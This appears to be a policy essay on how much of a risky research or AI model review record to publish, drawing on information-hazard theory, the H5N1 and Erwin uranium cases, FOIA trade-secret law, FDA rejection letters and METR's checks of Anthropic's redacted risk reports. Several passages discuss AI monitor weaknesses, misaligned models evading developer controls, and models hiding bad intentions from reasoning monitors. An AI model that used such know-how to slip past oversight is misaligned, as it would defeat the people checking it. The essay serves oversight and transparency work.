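*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies the ways true information can cause harm. A "data hazard" comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An "idea hazard" comes from a general idea whose details a skilled reader may be able to work out alone. Just showing that something is possible, as the first nuclear bomb did, can make others more likely to try it.

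A list of the experiments that worry experts most would help an attacker search through the countless ways to do harm, even if the information in it were already public. This is called an "attention hazard". *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples, neither of which required a leaked method. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers thought such weapons were useful, and developed its own. American worries about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological programme.

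The press can add to the problem. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) reports that scientists published their methods for building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, and that media coverage then spelled out the implications. Many people might read a newspaper article about the most frightening page of a panel's risk analysis, though few would read the analysis itself.

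Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may decide the idea is valuable. Lewis and colleagues think late attempts at secrecy are especially likely to backfire, because a public argument over whether to release something also advertises it. A routine notice about the 2019 bird-flu approvals would probably have attracted less interest than the discovery that officials hadn't announced them.

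Lewis and colleagues suggest judging how hazardous a piece of information is by how much it adds to what is already widely available. A harmful project usually needs several pieces of knowledge, and the most dangerous one to publish is the one that is hardest to discover, which may be a practical skill rather than an experimental result. Publication cannot be undone, and a record that is harmless today may be less so in ten years if techniques get cheaper.

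Whether a published approval helps someone do harm also depends on who reads it. A state weapons programme may already know what is in the record, and a person with no training couldn't use it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, conclude that the people who benefit most are in a "Goldilocks zone" between these two, able to apply the knowledge but not to have discovered it themselves.

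### Theft and threats

A record could also help someone who has no interest in the science. Bostrom's example is a burglar who knows where a family keeps its money and when they will be home. The equivalent for a laboratory is a thief who knows which freezer holds a virus and which person has the key. For an AI company, it is someone trying to steal a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it.

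Naming the site usually gives little help to someone planning harm, because NIH's database already lists the institution that receives each grant and scientists put their work addresses on their papers. A floor plan, a delivery schedule or a list of people with access would help much more. A safety plan could include all of these details, but a reader doesn't need any of them to judge whether an experiment is worth the risk.

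Some thieves would already work at the laboratory and wouldn't need the published record, so keeping approvals secret gives no protection against them. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory was behind the anthrax letters of 2001, though he died before any trial.

Publishing reviewers' names creates a different danger, which is harm to the reviewers themselves. Bostrom describes a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which people become targets because of information they have. A foreign intelligence service, for example, could approach a reviewer who has seen the full file. Reviewers could also become targets because of their decisions. Some scientists and health officials received death threats during the Covid-19 pandemic, and a panel that approved an unpopular virus experiment might receive them too.

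The scientists who propose the work are often public figures already, as Kawaoka and Fouchier were by 2019. Reviewers are less exposed, particularly if the record doesn't link their names to their votes. NIH already names the members of other committees, so it evidently accepts some of this risk. A specific threat would justify withholding a reviewer's name, but not the reviewers' fields of expertise or the decision itself.

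### What an adversary would learn from each part

The table shows how each of the nine parts of a decision record rates on the test from Lewis and colleagues. The ratings are rough, and an unusual case could change any of them.

| Part of the record | New information about a pathogen experiment | New information about an AI model | Likely hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a review took place | Almost none if the project is in a public database | A new model may be coming | Very low |
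| Subject | Possibly an original idea | Name and main abilities, which the company usually advertises | Low, unless the idea is new |
| Reviewers | Whom to threaten or bribe | The same | Mostly to the reviewers themselves |
| Criteria | What officials generally consider dangerous | Which abilities reviewers look for | Low, though exact thresholds could help a developer cheat |
| Evidence | Methods, expected genetic changes, ways to misuse the results | Working attacks on safeguards, test questions, unfixed software flaws | High |
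| Outcome | After a refusal, that experts took the danger seriously | After a refusal, that an unusually capable model may exist | Low to moderate |
| Conditions | Safety rules, possibly also locks and access lists | Types of safeguard, possibly also their exact settings | Low in outline, high in detail |
| Rationale | Why the benefits justified the risks | Why the remaining risk was acceptable | Low, unless it repeats the evidence |
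| Dissent | A danger the majority may have underestimated | A safeguard that one reviewer expects to fail | Low to high, depending on detail |

For a pathogen experiment, the most hazardous document is probably the analysis of possible misuse, like the one that worried Moritz in the Wisconsin review. A good analysis gathers scattered facts and shows which ones matter, so it could be dangerous even if every fact in it were already public.

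However, reviewers write an approval record before the experiment, so it can't contain the results. The Australian scientists behind the 2001 mousepox study were trying to control mouse populations, so their approval record might have described an unremarkable pest-control project. But another Australian group argued that people could have predicted the vaccine-resistant strain. If reviewers had predicted it, their record would have contained the dangerous idea.

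Refusals may need more care than approvals, because the record of a refusal might be the only public description of an experiment that nobody has tried. If a scientist gets permission and publishes the work, the general idea will come out anyway. A panel could still announce that it had refused a proposal to alter a flu virus because a safer method existed, without describing the alteration. ASPR has published roughly this much about the influenza centres' proposal, though without the reason.

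A published dissent is hazardous when it is specific. "One member thought the containment plan was inadequate" would help a laboratory's neighbours and be almost useless to a thief. If the member had explained that a particular door didn't lock, publishing that explanation would give the neighbours detail they didn't need and show a thief how to get in.

### Safeguards, tests and scores

The most dangerous information in an AI model's approval file is a weakness that has not been fixed. The file might contain the exact wording that makes the model ignore its rules, which an attacker could use immediately. Such weaknesses are not hard for a skilled tester to find. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) reports that a METR employee took three weeks to find several new ones in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal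 AI agents.

Publishing details of a weakness is less dangerous once the company has fixed it. A company that runs the model on its own computers can make the fix for every user at once, but people who have downloaded the weights can keep using the old version, so the information stays useful for longer.

Some descriptions of safety measures are more useful to an attacker than others. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards that catch particular violations. A company can usually explain how it trained a model to follow a set of principles without exposing a specific weakness, but a detailed description of a monitoring system could show an attacker what to avoid. Charnock and colleagues also worry that a misaligned model could use the same information to evade its developer's controls.

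*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out how much a company might show outside testers. The least open company would share a general list of safeguards and the types of incident it tracks. A more open company would add figures on how well its filters perform. The most open would also share the exact threshold at which a filter blocks a request, and the filter's weights. An attacker with the threshold and weights could privately test disguised requests until one passed.

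A performance figure is much less useful to an attacker. A reader can work out from Astra's 91.5% refusal rate that about one in twelve of the testers' tricks succeeded, but not which ones. An attacker could learn the same thing by trying tricks on the model, but members of the public can learn it only if the figure is published.

Test methods need more protection. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, warns that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be sensitive to share. For example, hackers could use a tester's method for making a model better at hacking. Publishing test questions can also be hazardous if they contain specialist knowledge about weapons. This danger is separate from the risk of cheating, which helps justify secrecy in the federal AI review.

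General scores for a model's abilities are easier to publish. If the model is already on sale, an attacker can test it directly. A high score for an unreleased model might attract thieves or alarm rivals into working faster. Charnock and colleagues raise the same concern about rivals when discussing figures on a company's internal use of computing power. Even so, Anthropic disclosed a large improvement in the hacking ability of its Mythos model before releasing it. But companies benefit from the publicity, so their willingness to publish a score is weak evidence that publishing it is safe.

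*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes, however, that if nobody discloses anything about an outside assessment, the public has no basis for judging whether the developer fixed the problems found.

### Why the advisers changed their minds about H5N1

The US government's biosecurity advisory board, NSABB, faced a real data hazard in October 2011, when some members received two manuscripts describing Fouchier's and Kawaoka's experiments on H5N1, with instructions to destroy them after reading. *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a *Nature* article republished by Scientific American, reports that members exchanged hundreds of emails over five and a half weeks. On 21 November the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials.

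This was the first time the board had recommended such a restriction. Grant reports in *Federal Biosecurity Panel Speaks* that more than 20 members later explained in *Nature* and *Science* that the potential harm of full publication exceeded the benefits. One of them, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, had been uncomfortable with redaction but came to believe that the work was too easy to repeat, and he didn't want to "put a recipe out there". In Bostrom's terms, the board thought the idea, but not the data, was worth spreading. Health officials needed to know that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, but not all of them needed instructions for making it do so.

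Four months later the board reversed its advice, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further changes (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012).

One reason was that the viruses now seemed less dangerous. The majority concluded that the mutations in the papers did not appear to produce a virus both highly harmful and able to spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it from another animal's coughs or sneezes. It killed ferrets only when researchers put extremely high doses into their windpipes, according to a statement from *Science* in CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*. Some board members hadn't understood this in November.

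The benefits also looked greater. The board saw new, unpublished information about how the virus was evolving in nature, which suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials recognise dangerous strains. It also worried that countries would share less information about flu if they thought the United States was withholding data that could protect them.

The last reason was practical. NIH's director told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws would make it impossible to quickly set up a system for sharing the data with selected people. The members then had to choose between publishing a paper in full and not publishing it. CTV News reported that one member said afterwards that the board would have preferred to keep its advice to redact. The vote is therefore poor evidence that the details were safe.

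The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data could help someone misuse the research soon. They also doubted that health officials would benefit in the near term, because existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread. Another member, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter that the speakers at the meeting had favoured publication, but the NIH official who directed the board disagreed.

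Reviewers today could learn more from how NSABB explained its decision than from the decision itself. The board published the vote, the majority's reasons and the minority's objections without describing the mutations. It disclosed nearly everything that Inglesby and Lipsitch would later request for each approval, even though the subject was one of the most sensitive in biology. The statement carried some risk because the minority said which of the two papers would be more useful for misuse, but by then anyone interested in either paper had surely heard of both.

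An earlier public explanation might also have prevented some of the trouble. NIH had commissioned this kind of research after a 2006 panel made it a priority. One member recalled that the panel paid close attention to laboratory safety, but that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface". If NIH had published its reasons for funding the experiments, a biosecurity expert could have noticed the lack of attention to misuse before anyone made the viruses.

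### The uranium spill in Erwin

In Erwin, Tennessee, officials hid safety failures while trying to protect military secrets. Nuclear Fuel Services makes fuel for the US Navy there. According to *Tenn. Nuke Accident Hidden From Public*, an Associated Press report published by CBS News, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at the plant on 6 March 2006, and a supervisor saw yellow liquid running into a hallway. If enough of the solution had collected in one place, it could have started an uncontrolled nuclear reaction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plant, thought such a reaction would probably have killed at least one worker or made them seriously ill.

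The public didn't hear about the spill for more than a year. In 2004, officials responsible for the Navy's reactors had found what they considered protected information on the NRC's website. The NRC responded by marking nearly all its documents about Erwin and a second fuel plant, in Lynchburg, Virginia, as "official use only", and it removed more than 1,740 documents from its public archive. The policy that required this was also marked "official use only".

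The secrecy also kept the public from using its right to request a hearing. In February 2007 the NRC ordered new requirements for the Erwin plant and gave the public 20 days to make a request. Nobody did, because the notice was in a document marked "official use only", as Physics Today's *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* (2007) explains, summarising The New York Times. The spill became public that spring, when the commissioners made an exception to their own rule so they could name the plant in a report to Congress.

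In July, the NRC released the order and a redacted transcript of a closed meeting about the plant's safety record (NRC 2007). Commissioner Edward McGaffigan had said at the meeting that protecting information from terrorists was "entirely separate" from dealing with an event that could have killed a worker. The NRC then published a new notice about hearings, and this time it received six requests. Those requests are direct evidence that people would have acted on the first notice if they had been able to read it.

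On 31 August, the commissioners overturned the 2004 policy. NRC (2007) announced that staff would remove the sensitive passages from new documents about the two plants and release the rest. Staff would also review about 1,900 older documents and release enough of them to show how the NRC had overseen the plants, including licensing decisions, inspection reports and penalties.

By the following May, the NRC had posted 58 reports of incidents at the two plants (NRC 2008). It had removed mainly building identifiers, which supports the distinction between naming a site and helping a thief find the right part of it. The NRC also said that incident reports help it spot safety problems that other plants may share.

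OMB Watch's *NRC to Release Documents on Spill* reports that the change covered only two plants and left the rules for nuclear reactors alone. An NRC spokesman warned that it might be hard to separate the plant's secret work for the Navy from its commercial work. Separating safety from security could be harder still for a pathogen experiment, because a full account of a dangerous virus might explain how to make it, whereas an account of a uranium leak needn't explain how to build a bomb. The Erwin case is better evidence against hiding every document about a site than for publishing any particular one.

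### The reply from computer security

Computer security experts have long argued that relying on secrecy, which they call "security through obscurity", also hides mistakes from the people who could correct them. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Swire, who argues that publishing software code helps its defenders more than it helps hackers. Flaws in code are hard to keep secret, and programmers who learn about a flaw can fix it. An army has less reason to publish a map of its minefields, because outsiders could teach it little about them.

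Shevlane and Dafoe show that the argument for publishing software flaws depends on several facts about how those flaws are found and fixed. Hackers can often find a flaw without help, so publication gives them less of an advantage. The manufacturer can usually write a complete fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet, often automatically. Researchers normally warn the manufacturer first, so the fix may be ready before the public hears about the flaw.

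Most of these conditions can fail for a pathogen. Making a scientific discovery is usually harder than finding a software flaw, so an attacker is less likely to have the information already. There may also be no fix, in which case publishing the method would warn defenders about a danger they couldn't remove. HIV, for example, still has no vaccine. Even if scientists develop a vaccine, people have to manufacture it, deliver it and agree to take it, and a virus can spread a long way in the meantime.

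AI is somewhere in between. A trick that defeats the safeguards on a company's servers is a lot like a software flaw, because the company can fix it with an update. But if the danger comes from what the model can do, and anyone can download the model, an update won't fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe think openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security. They were writing about research publications, including OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay releasing its GPT-2 language model, so their argument applies more to test methods than to the reasons for an approval.

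The computer security argument for disclosure is stronger when the mistake is in the review itself. A panel might overlook a safer method or overestimate how well a vaccine works, and a virologist could notice this from a general explanation of the decision. If the experiment hadn't started, the panel could correct the mistake by changing its decision, without needing a new drug or a software update.

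Secrecy about a hazard can make it harder to discover that the danger has been overestimated, as happened with a botulinum toxin. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of the toxin that they said existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence for fear of misuse, which severely limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment, according to Lewis and colleagues. When other laboratories received samples of the bacteria, they found that an existing antitoxin did work, so the hazard was much smaller than it had seemed.

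A few qualified laboratories were enough to make that correction, so the sequence didn't have to be public. But the laboratories knew there was something to check because the original scientists had published their conclusion.

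## When does commercial confidentiality justify withholding a decision?

Commercial confidentiality can justify withholding details of a company's product or plans for as long as a rival could use them. It seldom justifies withholding the decision itself or a general account of the reasons. The best evidence comes from drug regulation, where for years the FDA kept most of its reasons for refusing drugs secret and the companies left most of those reasons out of their own announcements.

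### What counts as a trade secret?

FOIA's Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and a much larger category, confidential commercial information. The second category consists of privileged or confidential information, either commercial or financial, that the government obtained from a person or company.

In 1983, in a case against the FDA, the federal appeals court in Washington defined a trade secret narrowly, as "a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process, or device" used to make or process goods. According to the Department of Justice's guide to FOIA, courts have accepted drug formulas and aircraft blueprints as trade secrets, but not general facts about how a product performs. In 2001, the same court ruled that an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets because they described the finished product rather than how the manufacturer made it. By that reasoning, a method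 of training an AI model could be a trade secret, but the share of harmful requests the model refuses in a test probably couldn't.

The test result might still be confidential commercial information. Courts ask whether the company has a commercial interest in the information, and a company can have one even in the outcome of a review. In 2021 a judge let the government withhold the names and locations of oil refineries that had applied for an exemption from fuel rules. The judge thought it was common sense that a refinery has a commercial interest in whether it applied and whether it succeeded. An AI company could make the same argument about a request for approval.

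In 2023 the appeals court in Washington made it harder to withhold information as commercially confidential. It held that the information must be commercial in itself, and that it isn't enough for its release to have commercial consequences. The case was about the names of government contractors, so it may affect the White House's attempt to withhold the names of the trusted partners in its AI review. In 2015 a judge had let the government hide which companies were taking part in a security programme because disclosure could affect them financially, but that reason alone would probably fail now. The government could make a stronger case by showing that the partners' names come from AI companies' customer lists.

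University research often falls outside the exemption. In a 2004 case against NIH, a court held that the research design of a scientist with no commercial purpose was neither a trade secret nor commercial information. But in 2007 another court protected the work of a professor who had applied for patents and set up a company. A university's bird-flu proposal might not qualify, even though NIH cited the theft of ideas as one reason for closing its reviews.

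The exemption also covers only information the government obtained from someone else. Reviewers write their own reasons for a decision, so the exemption should protect those reasons only where they repeat or reveal what the applicant submitted.

### How the Supreme Court changed the test

For 45 years, agencies that wanted to withhold business information usually had to predict that releasing it would cause some harm. Under a test from 1974, information was confidential if its release would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the company's competitive position. From 1992, the appeals court in Washington applied that test only to information that companies had to submit. The court protected information submitted voluntarily if the company didn't normally make it public.

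The Supreme Court abandoned the 1974 test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, the case began when a news organisation, Argus Leader Media, asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each shop took in through the food-stamp programme. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 shops but not the amounts. After a two-day trial, a judge found the predicted harm to the shops speculative and ordered the department to release the amounts. The department did not appeal, but a grocery trade group did, and it won in the Supreme Court.

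The Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner actually and customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy, but it did not decide whether the assurance is required. To treat information as confidential, an agency therefore no longer has to show that its release would cause substantial competitive harm. A separate 2016 rule lets agencies withhold information only if they foresee harm from its release. That rule may make competitive harm relevant again in some cases, but it doesn't apply where another law forbids disclosure.

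Three of the nine justices wanted to keep a weaker harm test. Justice Breyer argued in a partial dissent, summarised in the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*, that information should be withheld only if its release would also cause "genuine harm" to the owner's economic or business interests, and that embarrassment is not enough. He wrote that people use FOIA to examine the relationship between government and business, so information should not be withheld just because both prefer secrecy. The majority answered that companies may need assurances before they will cooperate with a federal programme.

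Breyer's concern applies to the federal AI review. Developers take part under nondisclosure terms, so most of what they hand over will easily pass the 2019 test. The government and a developer could therefore agree to withhold information that would merely embarrass them.

The ruling also gives agencies a simple way to disclose more. The Justice Department advises that if an agency tells companies in advance that it will publish certain information, that information is no longer confidential once they submit it. HHS could therefore announce that it will publish the outcome of every review with a short explanation. The AI reviewers could do the same, though a developer that disliked the condition could refuse to take part.

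### How long does a secret stay valuable?

A release date probably stops being commercially sensitive sooner than anything else in a decision record. Competitors who know it in advance can bring forward their own launches, but it has no commercial value once the model is on sale. A reviewer could protect the date by waiting until launch day to publish the approval. If the company cancels the launch, the date also loses most of its value, unless it reveals when the next model will arrive.

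An unfunded research idea can keep most of its value until the scientist publishes the results. If one funder turns it down, the scientist may take it to another, and a rival who had read the published refusal could do the experiment first. In many countries, publishing an invention before applying for a patent can also make it unpatentable.

An AI model's design and the amount of computing power used to train it are harder cases. Rivals might work out a new design within months, or the company might use it in several generations of models, in which case a record about an old model would reveal something about the latest one. Competitors could use the computing budget to estimate roughly what it would cost them to catch up. But outsiders rarely need either detail to judge an approval. They mainly need to know what the model can do and how well the safeguards work.

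A failed test is the most difficult case because the public may need to know about it for as long as the company wants to hide it. If the result were published, customers might leave, and competitors could avoid an approach that the company had paid to learn doesn't work. Losing customers isn't a good reason for secrecy if they would be leaving because the product is unsafe. Helping competitors may be a real loss, though, and it could last for years.

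### What drug companies left out

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug, using evidence the company submits. When it approves a drug, it publishes documents from its review. When it can't approve an application as it stands, it sends the company a "complete response letter", which lists the problems and may recommend how to fix them. Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Evolving Complete Response Letter Disclosure Practices* (2025) explains that the FDA historically did not release these letters unless it later approved the drug.

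The public could therefore read why FDA had approved a drug but usually had to rely on the company to learn why it had refused one. Herder, a legal scholar, called it puzzling in *Reviving the FDA's Authority to Publicly Explain* (2018) that the agency's openness initiatives left out the refusal letters, given the public health reasons for releasing them. The European Medicines Agency must publish its reasons for refusing drugs, according to Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015). Companies still apply there, so such a rule evidently doesn't drive them all away.

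In 2015, Peter Lurie and other FDA researchers published a study in The BMJ that compared the secret letters with the companies' press releases to measure how much the companies left out. *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (Karst and Torrente, 2015) describes the sample as 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013, 48 about conventional drugs and 13 about biological products.

| What FDA's letters contained | How much of it the press releases disclosed |
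|---|---|
| 687 reasons for not approving a drug | 93 (14%) |
| 32 demands for a new trial of safety or effectiveness | 19 (59%) |
| 7 findings of higher death rates among treated patients | 1 (14%) |

The first row comes from Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, a column by a campaigner who favours publishing the letters, and the other two from Pharmacy Times (2025). The 14% figure in the first row may make the companies look worse than they were, because press releases are short and the researchers didn't expect them to cover everything in a letter. The missing death rates are much harder to excuse, although there were only seven such letters. Outsiders couldn't check the results at the time because the letters were still secret. Some of the agency's staff wanted to publish them.

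*Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found even less disclosure at an earlier stage, when FDA declines to review an application. Companies publicly acknowledged only 16 of 103 such letters, and mentioned 35 of the 644 reasons FDA gave.

Companies are much more forthcoming about good news. According to CSPI's *The filing of new drug applications, generally kept secret by FDA*, they almost always announce that they have applied for approval, although FDA generally treats the existence of an application as confidential. Lurie, who by then led the consumer group CSPI, said this secrecy made no sense. It would also be hard to defend under the 2019 ruling, because information isn't customarily kept private if companies usually announce it in press releases.

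These studies matter for AI because AI developers also explain their own setbacks. For example, the public mostly relies on OpenAI's own explanation of why it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The drug studies show why a company's account is a poor substitute for the reviewer's, though they don't prove that AI companies are equally selective.

### What happened when FDA published its letters

FDA began to change its practice in July 2025, when it put more than 200 letters online. In its announcement, the agency cited the 2015 study and complained that companies often misrepresented its decisions. However, all the letters were about drugs that FDA had since approved, and Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* that most of the letters were already on the agency's website.

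The bigger change came in September, when FDA released 89 more letters and promised to publish new ones soon after sending them. Most of the 89 letters were about pending or withdrawn applications, according to Mondaq's *Transparency So Radical It Overlooks Law and Tradition*. Hogan Lovells' *FDA releasing complete response letters for drugs and biologics* reports that FDA said it would remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and private personal information but leave in the companies' names. The law firm knew of no company that FDA had asked to check the redactions.

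Evidence of harm comes mainly from companies that object to the policy. In April 2026, an unnamed drug company petitioned FDA to stop publishing rejection letters, or at least to give companies ten days' notice so they could object. The company claimed that FDA's letter to Immedica Pharma had given competitors a "roadmap" to approval, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*. BioSpace doesn't mention any competitor that used the letter or any sales that Immedica lost. That may be because a rival would need years to turn such a letter into a drug, so the lack of known harm after nine months is weak evidence that publication is harmless.

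BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters* reports that the petitioner also found letters about applications that companies had never announced. For those companies, the application's existence may have been the secret, and removing technical details would not have protected it. The same problem would arise if a government published its review of an unannounced AI model.

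Evidence of benefit is also thin. In BioSpace's *FDA freezes CRL trove as ‘radical transparency’ push hits speedbump*, analysts said that publication had changed how companies report refusals. One described investors' reaction as "unanimously positive" and thought the policy gave small companies with inexperienced managers some "guardrails". Repeating the 2015 comparison with newer letters could test these impressions. On *Complete Response Letters*, the web page for its database, FDA also predicts that developers will avoid each other's mistakes and bring treatments to patients sooner, but it's too early to tell whether they have.

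FDA has struggled to keep the policy going. Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters* reports that the agency stopped publishing the letters in April, after the petition. It resumed in July without explanation. By November it appeared to have paused again (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and similar business information without legal authority. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, told an industry conference that staff could be criminally liable for a mistake. Officials face no comparable penalty for redacting too much, so cautious staff have a strong reason to do it. FDA has proposed a rule to end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential, and its former commissioner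 asked Congress for explicit authority to disclose the letters' contents.

The expense of redaction may have been a bigger obstacle to publication than the principle of confidentiality. Scott Gottlieb, another former commissioner, wrote that he didn't publish the letters because of the staff time needed to redact them, and that the industry's objections never stopped him. MeriTalk reports that HHS is now testing an AI system that proposes redactions of trade secrets for human analysts to approve. The department says the system's error rate is below 5%. Leaving in a company's formula by mistake would do much more harm than removing a harmless sentence, and either could count as an error.

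### Rivals, bystanders and newcomers

Inglesby's view that public safety "outweighs concern over trade secrets" is an argument about what the law should be, because Exemption 4 doesn't require judges to weigh a trade secret against the public interest. His argument is more persuasive for pathogens and AI than for drugs, because patients can refuse a new drug but can't opt out of an epidemic or a cyberattack on their local hospital. Safety and trade secrets may also conflict less often than he implies, because a competitor usually couldn't sell the odds that a virus will escape or the reasons for rejecting a safer method.

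Companies reply that disclosure lets rivals benefit from work they didn't pay for. If a company spends years learning what evidence a regulator will accept and competitors can then read the answer for free, the company may invest less in uncertain projects or tell the regulator less. FDA presents much the same effect as a benefit, because it helps other developers avoid "blind alleys". Both can be right, because the same sentence in a regulator's letter might take away its recipient's advantage and spare another company's patients a useless trial.

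Drug companies can also rely on patents, which can stop a rival from selling the same drug even if the rival knows exactly how to make it. AI developers may depend more on keeping their methods secret. For AI, the strength of the confidentiality objection depends on what rivals would learn. If OpenAI published how it had made Astra so good at finding software flaws, competitors might build an equally dangerous model sooner. If it explained why an earlier safeguard had failed, it would lose a small advantage, but competitors might avoid the same mistake, which would make everyone else safer.

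Secrecy about the rules can also distort competition. According to Stan, the coalition that asked the White House to publish its AI framework believes that keeping it secret entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing the rules. A company that has read the framework can plan its tests and launch dates around the review and tell investors what to expect. A newcomer would have to guess, or ask the officials who will later review its model.

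The disadvantage may be small in practice. The review is voluntary and applies only to models with advanced hacking abilities, which few small companies can afford to build. The coalition's complaint also doesn't depend on any particular company having lost business. Developers of open models have more reason to worry. They can't withdraw a model after people have downloaded it, so they need to know the rules before they release it.

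Commercial confidentiality is a weak answer to this complaint. The government wrote the framework itself, and it didn't cite Exemption 4 when it refused to release the text. Publishing the framework's rules wouldn't expose the ideas in a developer's submissions. A small developer might well want the government to keep those submissions secret, since a larger rival could copy its one good idea before it reached the market.

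## How can a decision be disclosed in part, and who checks what is held back?

Reviewers can disclose part of a decision record by blacking out passages, summarising it, delaying its release or reducing it to a number. They can also show all of it to a few people who promise to keep it secret. Each method can mislead the public unless someone who has seen the full record explains what is missing. The best-documented attempt at this in AI is METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports. METR has checked marked redactions well but has had more trouble with facts Anthropic never put in a report.

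### Redactions that an outsider has checked

Anthropic blacks out some passages in its risk reports. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic explained that it removes text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. Its technical staff and some outside reviewers can read the redacted text, and Anthropic asks those reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

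METR first did this in October 2025, for a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR compared the full and redacted versions and asked:

- what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether Anthropic's public reasons for removing it were good ones
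- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's interest in transparency
- whether any redacted passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

The answer to the last question is probably the most useful to readers, who can't otherwise tell whether a redaction hides a minor detail or a fact the whole argument depends on. METR found the redactions fairly small and justified on balance. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance about the rest of the text.

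One redaction did affect METR's assessment. It covered an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4 compared with an earlier model. METR agreed that the figure should stay secret but asked Anthropic to summarise what it had removed. The public report now states that METR received such an estimate.

METR could also ask questions, and one of them led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Anthropic had first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure may not have been negligible.

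Anthropic made five redactions in its report on Opus 4.6, labelling four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR concluded in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that publishing any of the five would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought the safety label should also mention operational security, and that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. Making even these small corrections required reading the full text.

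### What a redaction check misses

A checker who compares two versions of a report sees only what the company wrote and then removed. During the Opus 4.6 review, METR learned privately that an automated scan for incentives that might encourage a model to seek power had failed to run on 4% of Anthropic's training environments. METR also learned of flaws in a test of how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. It mentioned both facts in its review but did not assess whether Anthropic's report should have included everything the company shared privately.

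The next review had no marked redactions to check. Anthropic's case that its models could not yet automate research relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed Opus 4.6 met its threshold, which was roughly that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the 16 had never directly answered that question, and the most reassuring answer available was only that the chance was below 50%. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but it called the report's evidence inadequate to show this and relied partly on its own tests.

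In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

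Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. That is a serious reason, but the redactions also protected Anthropic's commercial lead as it prepared to sell shares to the public, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

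| METR's publication | What readers couldn't see | What METR told them about it | Anthropic's control over METR's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A few marked passages on training and research | The redactions were justified on balance | Checked it before publication and changed nothing |
| March 2026 | Five marked passages | Publishing them would add little, but part of one could be public | Could redact or veto; METR reworded one minor point |
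| May 2026 | Survey details and internal monitoring | METR had not assessed whether Anthropic should have published them | Could redact or veto; did neither |
| November 2026 study | Most of the most informative evidence | Which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss | Could redact, and did so heavily |

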